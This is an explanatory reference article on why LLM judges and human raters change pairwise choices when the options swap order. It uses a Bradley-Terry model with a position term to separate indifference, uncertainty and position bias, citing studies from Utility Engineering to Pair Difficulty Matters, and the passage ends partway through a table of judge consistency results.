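# When a pairwise choice changes with the order of the options: indifference, uncertainty or bias

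## What a flipped choice is, and a model of how it arises

In a pairwise comparison, a rater looks at two options and picks the better one. Researchers use these comparisons to rank things that are hard to score one at a time, and developers of language models collect them in bulk, from people and from other models, to learn which of two answers is better. The order of the options should not matter, but it often does. A flip is a pair of judgments in which the rater picks a different option after the two swap places and nothing else changes. People who work with comparisons disagree about what a flip reveals.

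*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbot answers that differ in where an advertisement sits. In one pair, the user has asked for a short introduction to the Booking app and a list of its advantages. Both versions give the same introduction and the same six advantages, along with a sponsored line for Expedia, worded slightly differently to suit its place. The line comes at the end of version x, but interrupts version y right after the opening sentence. Suppose a language model is asked which version is better overall (the verdicts here are invented). It picks x when x is shown first, and y when the same two texts are shown in the opposite order.

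Call the place in which an option appears its slot. Asking in both orders can end in four ways:

- the rater picks x both times;
- the rater picks y both times;
- the rater picks the first slot both times, so x when x leads and y when y leads;
- the rater picks the second slot both times.

The last two are flips. The model in the example was perfectly steady about slots and contradicted itself about texts.

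Researchers call a language model in this role a judge. The example assumes a forced choice, where the rater must name one option and cannot answer "tie". Many studies allow ties, which makes their numbers harder to interpret.

### What the comparisons are for

Flips matter mainly because these judgments train other models. To improve a language model's answers, developers need a measure of quality that a computer can apply millions of times. They usually use a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, higher for better answers. They train it on comparisons, then adjust the language model until its answers earn higher scores. The comparisons used to come from people, but increasingly a judge supplies the feedback. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, note that judges also filter candidate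 answers while a finished system is running.

Nobody tells a reward model what number an answer deserves. The numbers come out of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into a scale. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) has it in its plainest form. Every item has a positive strength, and item i beats item j with a probability equal to i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Take logarithms, call the logarithm of a strength a score, and the log-odds of choosing x over y become the difference between their scores:

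P(x beats y) = σ(score of x − score of y), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent.

Training a reward model amounts to fitting this formula, with the reward model producing the scores. Each comparison in which the rater chose x over y adds a loss of −log σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r is the reward model's output, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. The loss doesn't take into account which slot each option was in. If the judge in the example had compared the two versions only once, the training data would record a win for whichever version came first, and the reward model would learn from it exactly as it learns from a win on merit. The resulting error can be hard to trace later. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which fits statistical models to judges' verdicts, keeps the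 displayed order in every record, because relabelling the preferred response as the first one would erase the information about slots.

### How often raters flip

Flips are common in both small and larger models. Feng and colleagues had three small models compare 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts disagreed on 25.3 percent of the pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4 percent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 76.2 percent for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Ai and colleagues also swapped the order for eight judges, including larger models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found a mean error of 31.4 percent, and the most consistent judge failed on 24.4 percent.

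Consistency looks far higher in an older study, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which collected comparisons of chatbot answers in ten Indian languages and repeated a tenth of the pairs with the answers swapped. The human raters and the only model judge, GPT-4-32K, were both over 90 percent consistent on average.

How often a judge is inconsistent depends heavily on how close the options are, so these results don't show that judges got worse after 2024. Feng and colleagues built an easy set, in which six models of very different ability wrote the six answers to each question, and a hard set, in which a single model wrote all six. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent judgments on 7.2 percent of the easy pairs and 25.0 percent of the hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat on 14.3 and 43.6 percent. Many pairs in the Indian-language study were probably not close, because they came from 30 models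 ranging from GPT-4o to Llama-2 7B, which finished near the bottom in every language.

All three studies let the rater answer "tie", so a move from "tie" to "x is better" counts as an inconsistency even though the rater hasn't reversed a preference. Forced choices could still produce more flips than these rates suggest, because a rater who says "tie" in both orders counts as consistent but might flip if forced to pick.

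The human figures also call for caution. Feng and colleagues tested 20 graduate-level annotators on 50 questions and found mismatches of 14.5 percent on easy pairs and 33.2 percent on hard ones. To prevent memory from affecting the answers, they gave the two orders of a pair to different people. This is sensible, but it counts ordinary disagreement between two people as inconsistency, even if neither would have flipped. In the study by Watts and colleagues, three annotators judged each pair and the majority decided, which can hide a good deal of individual inconsistency.

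Feng and colleagues label the rates for their three small models "positional bias", yet they describe their general measure of mismatches as capturing both positional bias and the judge's randomness. A judge that always picks the first slot and a judge that picks at random will both flip often, so telling them apart requires a model of how flips arise.

### A model with two quantities

The value gap, d, is how much better the rater holds x to be than y. It is positive when the rater favours x and negative when the rater favours y. The position pull, b, is the advantage an option gets from its slot alone, positive when the first slot is favoured. Both are in units of choice noise, which is the variation in a rater's answer when someone asks exactly the same question again, in the same order. Write P1 for the chance that the rater chooses x when x comes first, and P2 for the chance that the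 rater chooses x when x comes second. Then

P1 = σ(d + b)

P2 = σ(d − b)

With b at zero the two chances are equal and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model returns.

This model is widely used in research on judges. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, trace it to Davidson and Beaver (1977) and give each judge its own b. Liu and colleagues use the same form. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) includes a constant preference for the answer shown first, and *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a term for a judge's affinity with particular models. Ai and colleagues fit a version with a third verdict, "tie", to their human ratings.

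Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 verdicts from four datasets and found that adding one position term per judge cut the error in predicting held-out verdicts by 14 to 23 percent. They measured error as log loss, the kind of loss used to train reward models. Terms for response length or for a judge's bias toward its own model family reduced the error much less on their own. Correcting for bias can make the ranking less accurate when the judge has no bias. On a simulated unbiased judge, the bias-aware model in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* recovered 79 percent of the top-ranked items, compared with 86 percent for plain Bradley-Terry.

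What does the model imply about flips? The following derivation is this reference's own. Suppose that, once d and b are fixed, the two answers are independent, which is also what Cai and colleagues assume about the verdicts in their data. The chances of the four outcomes are then simple products:

- x twice: P1 × P2
- y twice: (1 − P1) × (1 − P2)
- first slot twice: P1 × (1 − P2)
- second slot twice: (1 − P1) × P2

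Write σ out in full, and all four products have the same denominator, (1 + e^(d+b)) × (1 + e^(d−b)). The numerators are e^(2d), 1, e^(d+b) and e^(d−b). Dividing each of them by e^d leaves the four outcomes in the proportions

e^d : e^−d : e^b : e^−b.

The value gap governs the two steady outcomes and the position pull governs the two flips. Adding up the flips and dividing by the steady outcomes gives

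odds of a flip = (e^b + e^−b) / (e^d + e^−d) = cosh(b) / cosh(d).

The function cosh(z), the average of e^z and e^−z, equals 1 at zero and rises equally in both directions. So a flip is more likely than not exactly when the position pull is larger in size than the value gap, regardless of which slot the pull favours or which option is better.

The condition also holds for a judge with no choice noise, which always returns the same verdict on the same prompt. Because d and b are measured in units of the noise, both grow without limit as the noise shrinks to zero. The odds of a flip then go to infinity if the pull is larger than the gap, and to zero if it is smaller. A noiseless judge therefore flips on every pair whose gap is smaller than its pull, and on none whose gap is larger.

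Noise alone can flip a forced choice at most half the time, because with no position pull (b = 0) the odds of a flip are 1/cosh(d), which never exceeds 1. If ties are available, the limit rises to two thirds, which is the rate for a rater who says "x", "y" and "tie" equally often in either order and so matches the earlier verdict one time in three. Llama3-8B-Instruct, at 76.2 percent, is over that limit, so the order of the options must have some effect on its verdicts. The other judges' rates are under the limit and, on this evidence alone, could come from noise, pull or a mixture.

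In a forced choice, the value gap must be about 2.9 for a rater with no pull toward either position to flip on only 10 percent of pairs. At that gap, the rater picks the better option 95 times in 100.

Among flips, d cancels out, and the share that go to the first slot is e^b / (e^b + e^−b). The direction of a flip is therefore evidence about the rater's slot habit, but not about which option the rater thinks is better. Among steady pairs, b cancels out instead, and the share that go to x depends only on d. Conditional logistic regression relies on the same cancellation, and Liu and colleagues use it to estimate each judge's position effect from pairs shown in both orders.

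The model assumes that a judge's two answers are independent and that each judge has a single pull, b, for all pairs. Both assumptions can fail. A person who remembers the earlier answer will not give an independent second one, though independence is a reasonable assumption for a language model that receives the two orders as separate prompts. The pull may vary from pair to pair, so treating it as constant is more of a convenience.

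### Three raters who flip

Suppose three raters must each choose between x and y. The first is indifferent between them and has a strong habit of choosing whichever option comes first. The second is uncertain, judging x slightly better, but noise almost hides the difference, and the order of the options has no effect. The third is biased, with a real preference for x and the same strong habit as the first rater.

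| Rater | d | b | P1 | P2 | x twice | y twice | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Any flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, with a slot habit | 0 | 3 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 90.7% | 0.2% | 91.0% |
| Uncertain | 0.2 | 0 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 30.2% | 20.3% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 49.5% |
| Biased | 1 | 3 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 86.5% | 0.2% | 86.7% |

A pull of 3 means taking the first of two equally good options 95 percent of the time. Real judges can have a stronger pull. On one dataset, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response in more than 99 percent of its verdicts on pairs shown in both orders. Between equally good responses, a 99 percent share corresponds to a pull of about 4.6.

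Suppose an observer sees one of these raters judge the pair once in each order and take the first slot both times. The indifferent rater does this 90.7 percent of the time and the biased rater 86.5 percent. An observer who began with even odds between the two should end at 51 to 49 in favor of the indifferent rater. The flip is practically no help in telling them apart, even though the indifferent rater has no preference and the biased rater would choose x 73 percent of the time without the slot habit.

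A single flip is slightly better at separating a slot habit from noise. Starting again from even odds, an observer who sees a flip towards the first slot should be about 79 percent confident that the rater is the indifferent one with the habit rather than the uncertain one. A flip towards the second slot would be almost conclusive evidence for the uncertain rater, since a rater with a pull of 3 hardly ever produces one.

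The indifferent rater differs from the biased one in the few swaps that do not end in a flip. In those swaps, the indifferent rater chooses x and y equally often, while the biased rater chooses x about seven times as often as y. One swap can't show this difference, because it gives only a single draw from P1 and a single draw from P2. Someone who knew both chances could calculate the value gap d, which is half the sum of the two log-odds, and the pull b, which is half their difference. For the biased rater, whose log-odds are 4 and −2, d is 1 and b is 3. Cai and colleagues prove a general version for many items. If a chain of comparisons links all the items, showing one pair in both orders is enough to determine the judge's scores and its pull. But their result concerns the underlying probabilities, and estimating those takes many verdicts, either from asking about one pair repeatedly or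 from pooling many pairs on the assumption that the judge's pull is the same in all of them.

### A small gap or a noisy rater

The model measures d and b in units of choice noise, and the size of that unit can't be determined from choice frequencies, even with unlimited repetition. The frequencies can therefore be the same for someone who has a definite opinion but reports it unreliably and someone who barely has an opinion. Suppose two raters privately score answers out of ten. One thinks x is better by two points, with noise on a scale of ten points. The other thinks x is better by a fifth of a point, with noise on a scale of one point. Both have a value gap of 0.2 in the model's units, so both choose x 55 percent of the time and flip on 49.5 percent of swaps.

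The same thing happens with a panel of judges. Liu and colleagues give each judge a sensitivity, which multiplies every difference in quality and so is the inverse of noise. Multiplying all the quality scores by a constant and dividing all the sensitivities by it leaves every prediction unchanged, so they set one judge's sensitivity to 1 by convention. Comparisons can then show that one judge is twice as sensitive as another, but not how much better, in absolute terms, either judge holds x to be.

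Position pull makes this worse when the analyst leaves it out. A common precaution is order averaging, which means asking in both orders and averaging how often the rater chooses x, so that a flip counts as one half. The biased rater's average is 55.1 percent, from 98.2 and 11.9 percent, and the uncertain rater's is 55.0 percent. The averages are nearly the same even though the biased rater's preference is five times as large, because position pull reduces the effect of that preference on the average. Order averaging removes the first slot's advantage and shows which option the rater prefers, but not how strongly.

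Liu and colleagues derive that, when the options are close in quality, a fit that ignores position estimates the judge's sensitivity as 1 − D² times its true value. Here D is the share of first-slot choices minus the share of second-slot choices when the options are equally good, which is tanh(b/2) in this report's notation. If a judge picks the first of two equally good options 90 percent of the time, D is 0.8 and the estimate is 36 percent of the true sensitivity. Across the 15 judges for which they could make the comparison, the predicted and observed shrinkage correlated at 0.99 on a log scale.

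Some judges that look noisy therefore do respond to differences between the options, but others do not. Llama-4-Scout's estimated sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once the fit included its pull toward one position. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which chose the first slot 99 percent of the time, ranked 17th of 18 judges in sensitivity when the fit left position out. When Liu and colleagues corrected for position on a separate set of questions, its estimated sensitivity was zero. Llama-4-Scout resembles the biased rater in the table and DeepSeek resembles the indifferent one, a difference that a count of their flips would not have shown.

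### Four readings of a flip

A flip can be interpreted in four ways, which do not all lead to the same training label. The first is indifference, where the rater considers the two options equally good and the forced choice turns a tie into a pick. The second is uncertainty, where one option may be better but the rater cannot reliably tell which. The third is position bias, where the rater has a preference but the order of the options overrides it. The fourth is that the flip leaves the preference undetermined, either because the two answers fit several states of mind equally well or because the rater may have no preference about the pair that is independent of how the question is asked.

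## The view that a flip means indifference

On the most charitable reading, a judge that answers "A" whichever way round the options come has no preference between them for the order to distort, and picks a letter only because the prompt requires one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defence of this view in *Utility Engineering*, a study of whether language models have coherent values. In Appendix G they call order effects "a learned strategy to represent indifference". This interpretation is important to their argument because their evidence of values consists of pairwise choices, and a model that followed the letter instead of the outcome would seem to have no values at all.

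### From answers to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They showed models two descriptions at a time, asked which event they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair ten times in each order at a temperature of 1, which means the model draws its answers according to the probabilities it has computed. They measured a model's preference for event x over event y as the share of the 20 answers that chose x. This is order averaging, so a model that answers "A" all 20 times scores one half.

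To put all the outcomes on one scale, they fit a Thurstonian model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry. Every outcome has a utility that varies from one comparison to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, which gives

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ of x − μ of y) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is one half, x wins 84 percent of the time. Equal means give one half. So does anything close to infinite variance, which will matter below.

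A good scale should predict choices on pairs left out of the fit. For GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities correctly predicted the choice on 92.0 percent of these pairs, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answers at random. Such fits are repeatable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reused the method, and all 28 of its fits passed 85 percent.

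With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and the default budget covers about 9,000. The sampling procedure favours pairs whose fitted utilities are close together. The order of the options has the most influence on choices within these pairs, so the treatment of flips matters more than it would in a random sample.

### The argument, premise by premise

Someone who must tick a box but has no opinion might always tick the first one. That wouldn't be a reason to dismiss their other opinions. Appendix G applies the same reasoning to language models.

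1. When a model fails to pick the same outcome in both orders, it often picks the same letter instead, and it tends to favour that letter across all its low-confidence pairs. GPT-4o favours "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favours "B".
2. A chooser with no preference still has to answer, and a fixed letter serves as well as a coin toss.
3. If the fixed letter stands for indifference, counting those pairs as 50–50 should help a single utility scale predict the model's other choices.
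4. It does help. Across a wide range of models, averaging over both orders gives markedly better held-out accuracy.
5. So the fixed letter is how models express indifference.

Mazeika and colleagues also observe that order effects become rare in larger models, which more often choose the same outcome in both orders. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders. But it takes the money in both orders when the sum is $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum is $1,000. If it simply answered "A" every time, changing the sum would not change its answers.

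The view also fits other researchers' findings on close pairs. Feng and colleagues' judges contradicted themselves far more often when the same model had written both answers, which gives a judge the fewest differences to compare.

The main experiments covered 23 models that are now old, 18 of them open-source and 5 proprietary (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2). In Appendix G, the comparison of fits covers many models, but the letter pattern comes from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the car example from GPT-4o alone.

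### Averaging improves the fit either way

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Mazeika and colleagues call the improvement in fit from averaging "strong evidence", but averaging would also improve the fit if the order of the options were overriding real preferences.

Order averaging shows which option a rater prefers even when there is a pull. With enough answers, the averaged share for x exceeds one half exactly when d is positive, however large b is.

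The biased rater from the earlier table has a value gap of 1 and a pull of 3. If it judges many separate pairs with that same gap, it has a real preference in every pair. If we ask about each pair ten times in a single random order, the first option wins almost every time, so the better option comes out ahead in only about half of the pairs. A utility scale has no term for the slot, so it cannot predict which half. If we instead ask ten times in each order and pool the answers, the better option leads in 65 percent of the pairs, trails in 5 percent and ties in 30 percent. When there is a winner, it is the better option 93 percent of the time. Averaging over the two orders makes the data usable even though the rater was not indifferent about any pair.

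Liu and colleagues also improved their predictions by accounting for order, but their position term treats always choosing the first option as a bias toward that position. Two opposite interpretations of the same answers both improve the fit, so the improvement isn't evidence for one over the other.

A score of one half doesn't establish indifference either. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of models choosing between human and model-written texts, notes that a selector that always takes the first text will score 0.5 on anything. Order decided between 8 and 84 percent of the items in its runs, with a median of 40 percent. If all of those items showed indifference, some selectors would have almost no preferences and others nearly complete ones. That conclusion would rest on a score that a habit of picking one position produces automatically. Even within the Thurstonian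 model, one half doesn't have to mean equal utilities, because a large variance has nearly the same effect as equal means. The fit could record a flip as an outcome whose utility is very uncertain.

If a model is indifferent between the options in a pair that flips, its repeated answers should split evenly between them once both orders are pooled. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) ran this check with three models choosing paint colours for a child's room, in four tiers of quality. At temperature 0, every model picked the same position at least 98 percent of the time in every tier, which would count as almost total indifference under Appendix G. At temperature 1, with many repetitions, eight of the twelve combinations of model and tier showed a statistically significant preference. The other four could be real indifference or a preference too weak to detect.

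This is direct evidence against equating "always A" with a gap of zero, though the models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) were small. It also shows a limit of the temperature-1 sampling in *Utility Engineering*. The biased rater above chooses the better option only 55 percent of the time after averaging, and 20 answers are too few to tell 55 percent from 50.

### What the car is worth

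The car example is better evidence than the fit because it varies the gap between the options. It shows that GPT-4o has a preference between cars and money that stops holding somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, but not that GPT-4o values the car at $3,000.

Suppose a judge has no choice noise and a fixed pull toward the first slot, and the value it places on money rises with the logarithm of the amount, the curve that Mazeika and colleagues fit to quantities of other goods. It flips when the difference in value between the two options is smaller than the pull. Let V be the dollar value it places on the car. If it flips at $3,000 but not at $1,000 or $10,000, then $3,000 must be closer to V, in ratio, than either of the other prices is, which is true for any V between about $1,730 and $5,480. A judge that values the car at $5,000, and would always choose it over $3,000 if the slots had no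 effect, could therefore give the same six answers.

Mazeika and colleagues sometimes make a weaker claim, that the flips reflect "a lack of strong opinion on intermediate trade-offs". This is easier to defend, but it depends on how strong the preference between the options is compared with the effect of their order, and Appendix G doesn't estimate the order effect. Testing prices between the three they used would show whether the flips occur at a single price or across a range.

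The trend with size is ambiguous for a similar reason. The odds of a flip are cosh(b)/cosh(d), so flips become rarer if larger models have either wider value gaps or a weaker pull. The trend also doesn't hold in every recent model. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two attributes a future update should improve. GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B were close to order-invariant, while Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B picked a different winner when the order changed on nearly half of all decisive pairs. It would be odd if Claude-Sonnet-5 had no preference on that many pairs. The study counts each such disagreement as a tie, which it warns pulls a slot-sensitive model's scores toward 50 percent.

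### A strategy or a default

Even if every flip came from a pair with a tiny gap, the claim of "a learned strategy" would need further support, because it implies that training taught the model to use a letter as a signal. A much simpler explanation is that the model always leans slightly toward one letter by default, and this lean decides the answer when nothing else does.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports an experiment in which twelve models chose among financial assets with stated returns and risks. For models with open weights, the researchers could read the logits, the internal scores that determine the probability of each answer, instead of inferring them from choices. Moving an option can change the value a model attaches to it, but the ranking of options stays fairly stable, and the effect is visible in choices only near indifference.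 This supports the idea that flips happen when a model values the options almost equally. But because position changes how strongly a model favours an option, the flip comes from a bias and isn't the model's way of expressing no preference.

Several other facts sit awkwardly with a code:

- In the prompts of *Utility Engineering*, "A" is always the first option, so "always A" may be an attraction to the letter itself. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which bias toward the label outweighed bias toward the position. A model could acquire such a bias without any notion of indifference.
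- The favoured slot changes with the material. Yin and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini leaned toward the first colour in the two best tiers and toward the second in the two worst. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of replications in political science, found nearly equal flip rates of 8.8 and 8.5 percent in two studies, with a lean toward the second slot in one and almost none in the other.
- The models that *Utility Engineering* lists for most of its experiments are all chat models. Without a comparison to models before that training, nothing in the experiment shows where the habit came from.

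One result favours the strategy. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated a separate constant for position from models' choices among priced options, and found little or no systematic order bias in GPT-4o. A fixed pull toward "A" should have appeared there too, so GPT-4o's behaviour with the car was probably not a constant habit. The model may behave this way only when it has no clear favourite, or it may have a pull that varies with the question. Prompts that offer a neutral option, discussed later, would test this more directly.

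### The public dispute

Appendix G was a response to critics who, after the paper appeared, pointed to comparisons in which the order of the options influenced a model's answer more than its supposed preference did. One critic accepted that averaging over orders protected the results, but thought the pattern suggested that the preferences were weak at best and outweighed by other heuristics. Mazeika replied that an indifferent person might also always pick "A", and that random utility models correctly represent this as indifference. Another defender argued that order is one more source of the variance that a Thurstonian model already includes, which differs from Mazeika's defence because it treats the effect of order as variance rather than as a sign of indifference.

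A critic who had rerun part of the study asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between saving one person from a terminal illness and receiving $30. The model had a 68 percent chance of taking the money when saving the person was listed first, but a 99.999 percent chance of saving the person when that option was listed second.

The log-odds of saving the life are about −0.75 in one order and 11.5 in the other. The formulas in the previous section then give a gap d of about 5.4 and a pull b of about −6.1, toward the second slot. With no pull, the model would save the life more than 99 percent of the time. If the numbers are right, the model overwhelmingly prefers saving the life even though its choice flips, and recording the pair as 50–50 would be badly wrong.

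The numbers may not be right. Mazeika tried the same prompt and got more than a 95 percent chance of saving the life, which would mean no flip. The critic's own repeats ranged from roughly 60 percent for the money to 90 percent for the life. But combining any of these figures with the critic's 99.999 percent for the other order gives a gap above 5 and a pull above 4 in size. Mazeika also pointed out that nearly all the dollar amounts have lower fitted utilities than the lives. That answers the worry that GPT-4o-mini values $30 more than a life, but it makes indifference an even less plausible explanation for a flip on this pair.

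The critic suggested estimating a separate utility for the favoured slot alongside everything else, and guessed that it would be worth a great many dollars. This utility is the position term b. The critic then backed away from the idea, finding the argument about neutrality in forced choices reasonable. That argument is a reasonable account of some flips, but the life-or-$30 question shows why it needs checking for each pair.

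### One scale or several

The argument from fit also assumes that a model has a single utility scale. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) dispute this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, and name *Utility Engineering* as an example of the approach they reject. They asked seven open-weight models to compare cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes by funniness, and people by who should be sacrificed in a car accident, using both orders of the options, four wordings and randomised labels.

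Their test relies on a rule that holds in every model where each item has one score plus independent noise. If x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x must beat z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The language models' choices broke this rule more than noise could explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues looked only at answers given with the options in one fixed order, so a slot effect that averaging removes cannot fully explain them.

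They propose that a model draws on several consistent rankings, one at a time, and they estimate how many. The effective number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the accident dilemmas. A single scale therefore describes some models well on some questions. Mazeika and colleagues found preference cycles in under 1 percent of sampled triads for their largest models, while most of the seven models here were much smaller.

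A model with several rankings could also look indifferent. If half of its answers came from a ranking that strongly favours x and half from one that strongly favours y, the average would be 50–50 with no indifference in either ranking. But its answers would then vary when the same question was repeated in the same order, so this doesn't explain a model that answers "A" all 20 times.

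## The view that a flip means uncertainty

Suppose someone has to say which of two Roman emperors reigned longer and has no idea. One answer is right, but the person might name whichever emperor the question mentions first, in which case swapping the names would change the answer. On the uncertainty view, many flips happen because the person choosing lacks enough evidence to decide, so the order of the options determines the answer.

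Indifference can produce the same answers as uncertainty, but the two differ when the rater learns more. An encyclopaedia would settle the question about the emperors, but someone who likes two paint colours equally has nothing to look up. It would be misleading to call a judge indifferent if it flips between two proofs and can't find the mistake in one of them, because a better judge would pick the sound proof both times.

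### Noise and lack of knowledge

"Uncertainty" can mean choice noise, or it can mean that the rater has too little evidence about which option is better. The uncertain rater in the earlier table was noisy. The person guessing about emperors may have no noise at all, because they can guess by always naming the emperor listed first.

The temperature setting changes how random a language model's answers are without changing the model's knowledge. At a temperature of 0, the model gives its most probable answer, whereas at 1 it samples an answer according to its probabilities. A judge that gives "A" a 51 percent chance and "B" a 49 percent chance will often give different answers to the same question at 1, but hardly ever at 0.

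In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. At temperature 1, an average of 13.3 percent of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the model's most common verdict on the same question. These differences were concentrated in a minority of questions. The rate for the median question was only 4 percent for one model and 6 percent for the other, but each model had eight questions with a rate above 20 percent. At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

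Repeating the question removes noise, but it doesn't help a judge that can't tell which answer is better, because the majority of 50 guesses is still a guess. Yagubyan calculates that a majority vote over 11 trials would match the 50-trial majority 95 percent of the time on average, which is useful for finding out what the judge tends to say. The judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. Many of their verdicts were steady even though the average difference between the two answers to a question was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

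The study can't isolate noise, however, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers from one trial to the next, so a change of verdict could come from the new order or from chance. The paper also uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote. In the per-question results, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on 11 questions, and on ten of those the verdict was "A". Depending on which meaning applies, the judge either chose the first answer every time on those ten questions, whoever wrote it, or chose GPT-4o-mini's answer every time, wherever it appeared.

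### Asking again without swapping

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) kept the order fixed, so the results are a cleaner measure of noise. Four judges at temperature 0 compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer. The 500 user requests in Arena-Hard gave 5,000 comparisons, and each judge made every comparison ten times. The 805 requests in AlpacaEval 2 gave 8,050 comparisons.

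| Judge | Chance that two identical runs disagree, Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge, changed its verdict at least once on 12.5 percent of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On those, two runs disagreed 39.6 percent of the time, and in half of them the verdicts split three to seven or closer. So the judge was nearly deterministic on most comparisons and close to random on a small share. Ayyagari treats the comparisons with changing verdicts as a stand-in for close calls, while noting that an ambiguous request could also make the verdict change.

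If flips come from noise alone, swapping the options should change the verdict exactly as often as repeating the question in the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with itself on about 5 percent of repeats here, compared with the 7.2 percent on easy pairs and 25.0 percent on hard pairs that Feng and colleagues found after a swap. The comparison is loose because neither study ran both checks on the same pairs, and a set made up entirely of close pairs would probably produce more disagreement on repeats too. Claude Haiku 4.5 would make a better test because it has so little noise that almost any flip would have to come from the order.

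Ayyagari swapped the order of the answers only in a pilot, which used 80 requests and answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, disagreed with itself on 2.86 percent of repeats in one order and 2.89 percent in the other, and the same model won overall in both. Ayyagari concludes that this rules out position bias for this pair of models. The similar rates don't support that conclusion, because a judge that always picked the first answer would also have similar rates, both zero. The fact that the same model won in both orders is better evidence, but it rules out only a bias strong enough to outweigh the difference between the two models. Ayyagari grants that a position effect could remain on near-ties.

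The rates are probably too low. Ayyagari did not stop the cloud service from returning stored answers, which would hide some variation, and every judge ran on a single platform. The rates also count a move from a win to a tie as a change.

### Why a flip on a close pair costs little

Flips may do less harm than their number suggests if they come from close calls. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue this in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, using the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, if the true scores of two items differ by Δ, the stronger item's chance of winning is e^Δ times the weaker item's, so the logarithms of the two chances differ by Δ. A verdict that goes the wrong way therefore lowers the model's log-likelihood, which measures how well a set of scores fits the verdicts, by Δ.

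Under the Bradley-Terry model, the stronger item wins 52.5 percent of the time when the gap in strength is 0.1 and 95 percent of the time when it is 3, so there should be many reversals on close pairs and almost none on far ones. The size of the error in a reversed verdict equals the gap, so it is thirty times larger in the second case. Brocai and Becker conclude that inconsistency on close pairs is expected noise that averages out over many comparisons, whereas inconsistency on far pairs is evidence of a real error. A consistency rate that counts every pair equally combines both kinds, and most of the inconsistency comes from close pairs.

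Brocai and Becker first tested the argument in a simulation. Every simulated judge agreed with a simulated human on exactly 60 percent of pairs, and the judges differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. Judges whose disagreements fell more often on far pairs produced worse rankings. These differences in ranking quality shrank when Brocai and Becker raised the agreement rate, because every judge then came close to the correct ranking.

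Brocai and Becker used texts that people had already rated. They took 200 texts from CLEAR, a set of school reading passages, which teachers had compared in pairs for how easily students would understand them. They also took 200 essays by tenth-graders, graded from 1 to 6, from ASAP 2.0, a set of student writing. Six judges from three model families compared the texts in both orders. In the table, "close" means the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in human ratings, and "far" means the quarter with the largest. "To first" means the share of flips in which the judge chose whichever text came first in both orders.

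| Judge | CLEAR, same text chosen: close | Far | Flips to first | ASAP, same text chosen: close | Far | Flips to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 61% | 74% | 85% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 97% | 62% | 84% | 3% |
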